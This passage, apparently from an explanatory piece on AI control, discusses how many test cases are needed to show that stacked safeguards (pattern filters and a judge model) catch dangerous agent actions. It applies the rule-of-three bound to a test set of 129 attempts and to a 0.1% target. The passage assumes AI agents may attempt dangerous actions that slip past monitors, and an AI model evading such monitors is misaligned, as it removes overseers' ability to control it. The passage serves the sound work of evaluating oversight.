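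The operator also has to test the safeguards together, which takes more cases than most companies would expect. In one of Yang's test sets, no dangerous action got past both the patterns and a judge in 129 attempts. By a standard approximation, zero misses in *n* trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 2.3%. To support a claim that three monitors together miss only 0.1% of dangerous actions, a company would need to try about 3,000 such actions in a test environment with none getting through.
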